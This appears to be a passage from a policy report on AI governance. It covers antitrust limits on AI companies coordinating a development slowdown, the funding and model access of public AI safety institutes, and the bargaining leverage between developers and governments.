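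The consumers have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that they shared an opinion. Four executives can all say that slower would be better without agreeing how much slower, and Anthropic could lawfully delay its own training run if it decided alone. The consumers would also struggle to show what a better model would have been worth to them. But if the companies had agreed on limits during those weeks of private talks, they would face a real legal risk.

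If AI companies agreed to limit competition for the sake of safety, their good intentions might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly because cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court would not accept the argument that competition itself was harmful. European law is no more lenient. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back something dangerous. Under the 1978 ruling, an American court might refuse to consider that difference.

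The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and freedom to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

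They have reason to be suspicious, because a joint pause would spare the leading companies the cost of racing each other and could turn into an agreement on prices or customers. But the two requests are consistent. A company that thinks the race is too fast, but would lose business by slowing down alone, would want either a law or an agreement.

Most of the competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. Companies can seek guidance by requesting a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. A letter would be quick by legal standards, but it would not stop consumers from suing.

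Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by limiting cooperation to sharing information about attacks on their systems, or to supporting common safety tests that leave each company to decide on its own launches. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the coronavirus pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The law is mainly about increasing supply, so a court might not accept the defence for an agreement to slow AI development.

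A statute that required a slowdown would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law need no agreement with each other. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a suitable procedure. If a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause, and other developers would be notified and pause related work. They would resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. Legislators would have to decide which work counted as related and who would run the test.

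### Public institutes and the companies they test

Three public bodies could do much of that work: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. The figures below date from 2024 and 2025, and some have probably risen since.

| Body | Staff and money | Pay | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 | The ordinary federal scale stopped at $195,200 | By agreement with each company |
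| British institute | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | Up to about £145,000 | By agreement with each company |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, many working on other AI policy | Roughly €50,000 to €100,000 for early technical posts | Can demand documents and access, and fine companies that refuse |

At $300,000 a person, including overheads, $10 million pays for about 33 people, with nothing left for computers. Anthropic's operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of the British institute's annual budget in about 11 hours. In 2025, Anthropic advertised many research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, excluding shares.

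Britain has nevertheless hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom accepted lower pay because they cared about the work. Keeping such experts is harder. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano led the same institute's safety work before joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. These moves spread expertise, but officials who may want a job at a company have a reason not to anger it.

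The British and American institutes also depend on the companies for access to models. A developer can decide when they get a model, for how long, and whether they can test it without its safeguards. When the two institutes tested early versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in late 2024, they cautioned that they had limited time and resources. A developer could give an institute less time with its next model if the institute published an embarrassing result. The AI Office has the advantage of a legal right to examine models, but it needs enough specialists to know what to ask for.

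Amodei would let the government license outside organisations to run the compulsory tests he wants, and Lifland supports the idea. Licensed testers would let a small agency examine more models, if it could also check the testers. American aviation regulators relied heavily on Boeing's own staff to approve the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people.

Congress could pay for more inspectors with a fee on developers. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone at its late-2026 revenue rate, nearly seven times what Congress allowed the American institute in 2024. The US nuclear regulator already gets most of its budget from the nuclear industry. The fee would have to be compulsory and fixed by law, so that a company could not withhold it after a bad report.

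Inspectors would need new methods to check compliance with a slowdown. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that national AI institutes work together to build the technical capacity for verification. Inspectors could find a huge training run from a data centre's records much more easily than thousands of small experiments. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to limit the total computing power that companies use for AI research, which would cover the experiments too. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from customer use on the same chips.

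### Threats that companies and governments can carry out

A company that dislikes these rules can threaten to leave or to withhold its product. The threat is credible if the company can act on it quickly and would lose less by acting than by giving in. In 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada after Parliament passed a law to make it pay publishers. News brought Meta little money, so it had little to lose by carrying out its threat. Google, which valued news more, agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

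An AI developer can delay a model in a small country at little cost, but leaving the whole European Union would be much more expensive. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might stop operating there if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

A developer's least convincing threat is to leave the United States. It could open a laboratory in London or Toronto, but many of its staff would refuse to move, and it would still have to pay for the American data centres it had rented. The US government could also try to stop it from taking its model weights abroad. Refusing to sell to the government would give a developer little leverage if several rivals would take the work. Its bargaining position is strongest while it alone has a model that the government urgently needs, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but that advantage may last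 only months.

If rival developers also refused to supply the Pentagon, the government would have a bigger problem, but competition law discourages them from refusing together. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' fees. Developers that jointly refused to supply the Pentagon until it changed its terms could face a similar case.

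Some of the government's threats are weaker than they look. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.15% of its revenue at the late-2026 rate. The $100,000 fee that President Trump introduced in September 2025 for many new skilled-worker visas would cost the company $50 million for 500 recruits, or about six and a half hours of revenue. Refusing the visas would hurt Anthropic more, because it could not easily replace those recruits, but some of them would go to work for foreign competitors.

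Control over land and electricity gives governments slower but more serious leverage. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The company plans to replace this capacity with its own dedicated infrastructure. A state that refused a building permit or a grid connection could keep Anthropic paying the higher price for months, though another state might welcome the project. A refusal would be more credible if the local grid were short of power. If officials refused only after a dispute over safety tests, the company could argue in court that they were punishing it.

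Chips are harder to get elsewhere. The US government can restrict their export, which gives it a strong hold over a developer that wants to build in the Gulf. It has less control over chips already in American data centres, where it would need a law such as the Defense Production Act to give government work priority. The Netherlands also has some power over chip supply, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. But blocking those machines would affect new chip factories years before it slowed any particular model, and would hurt ASML and its customers around the world. The Dutch government is therefore unlikely to use this power to punish a developer for failing to file an incident report.
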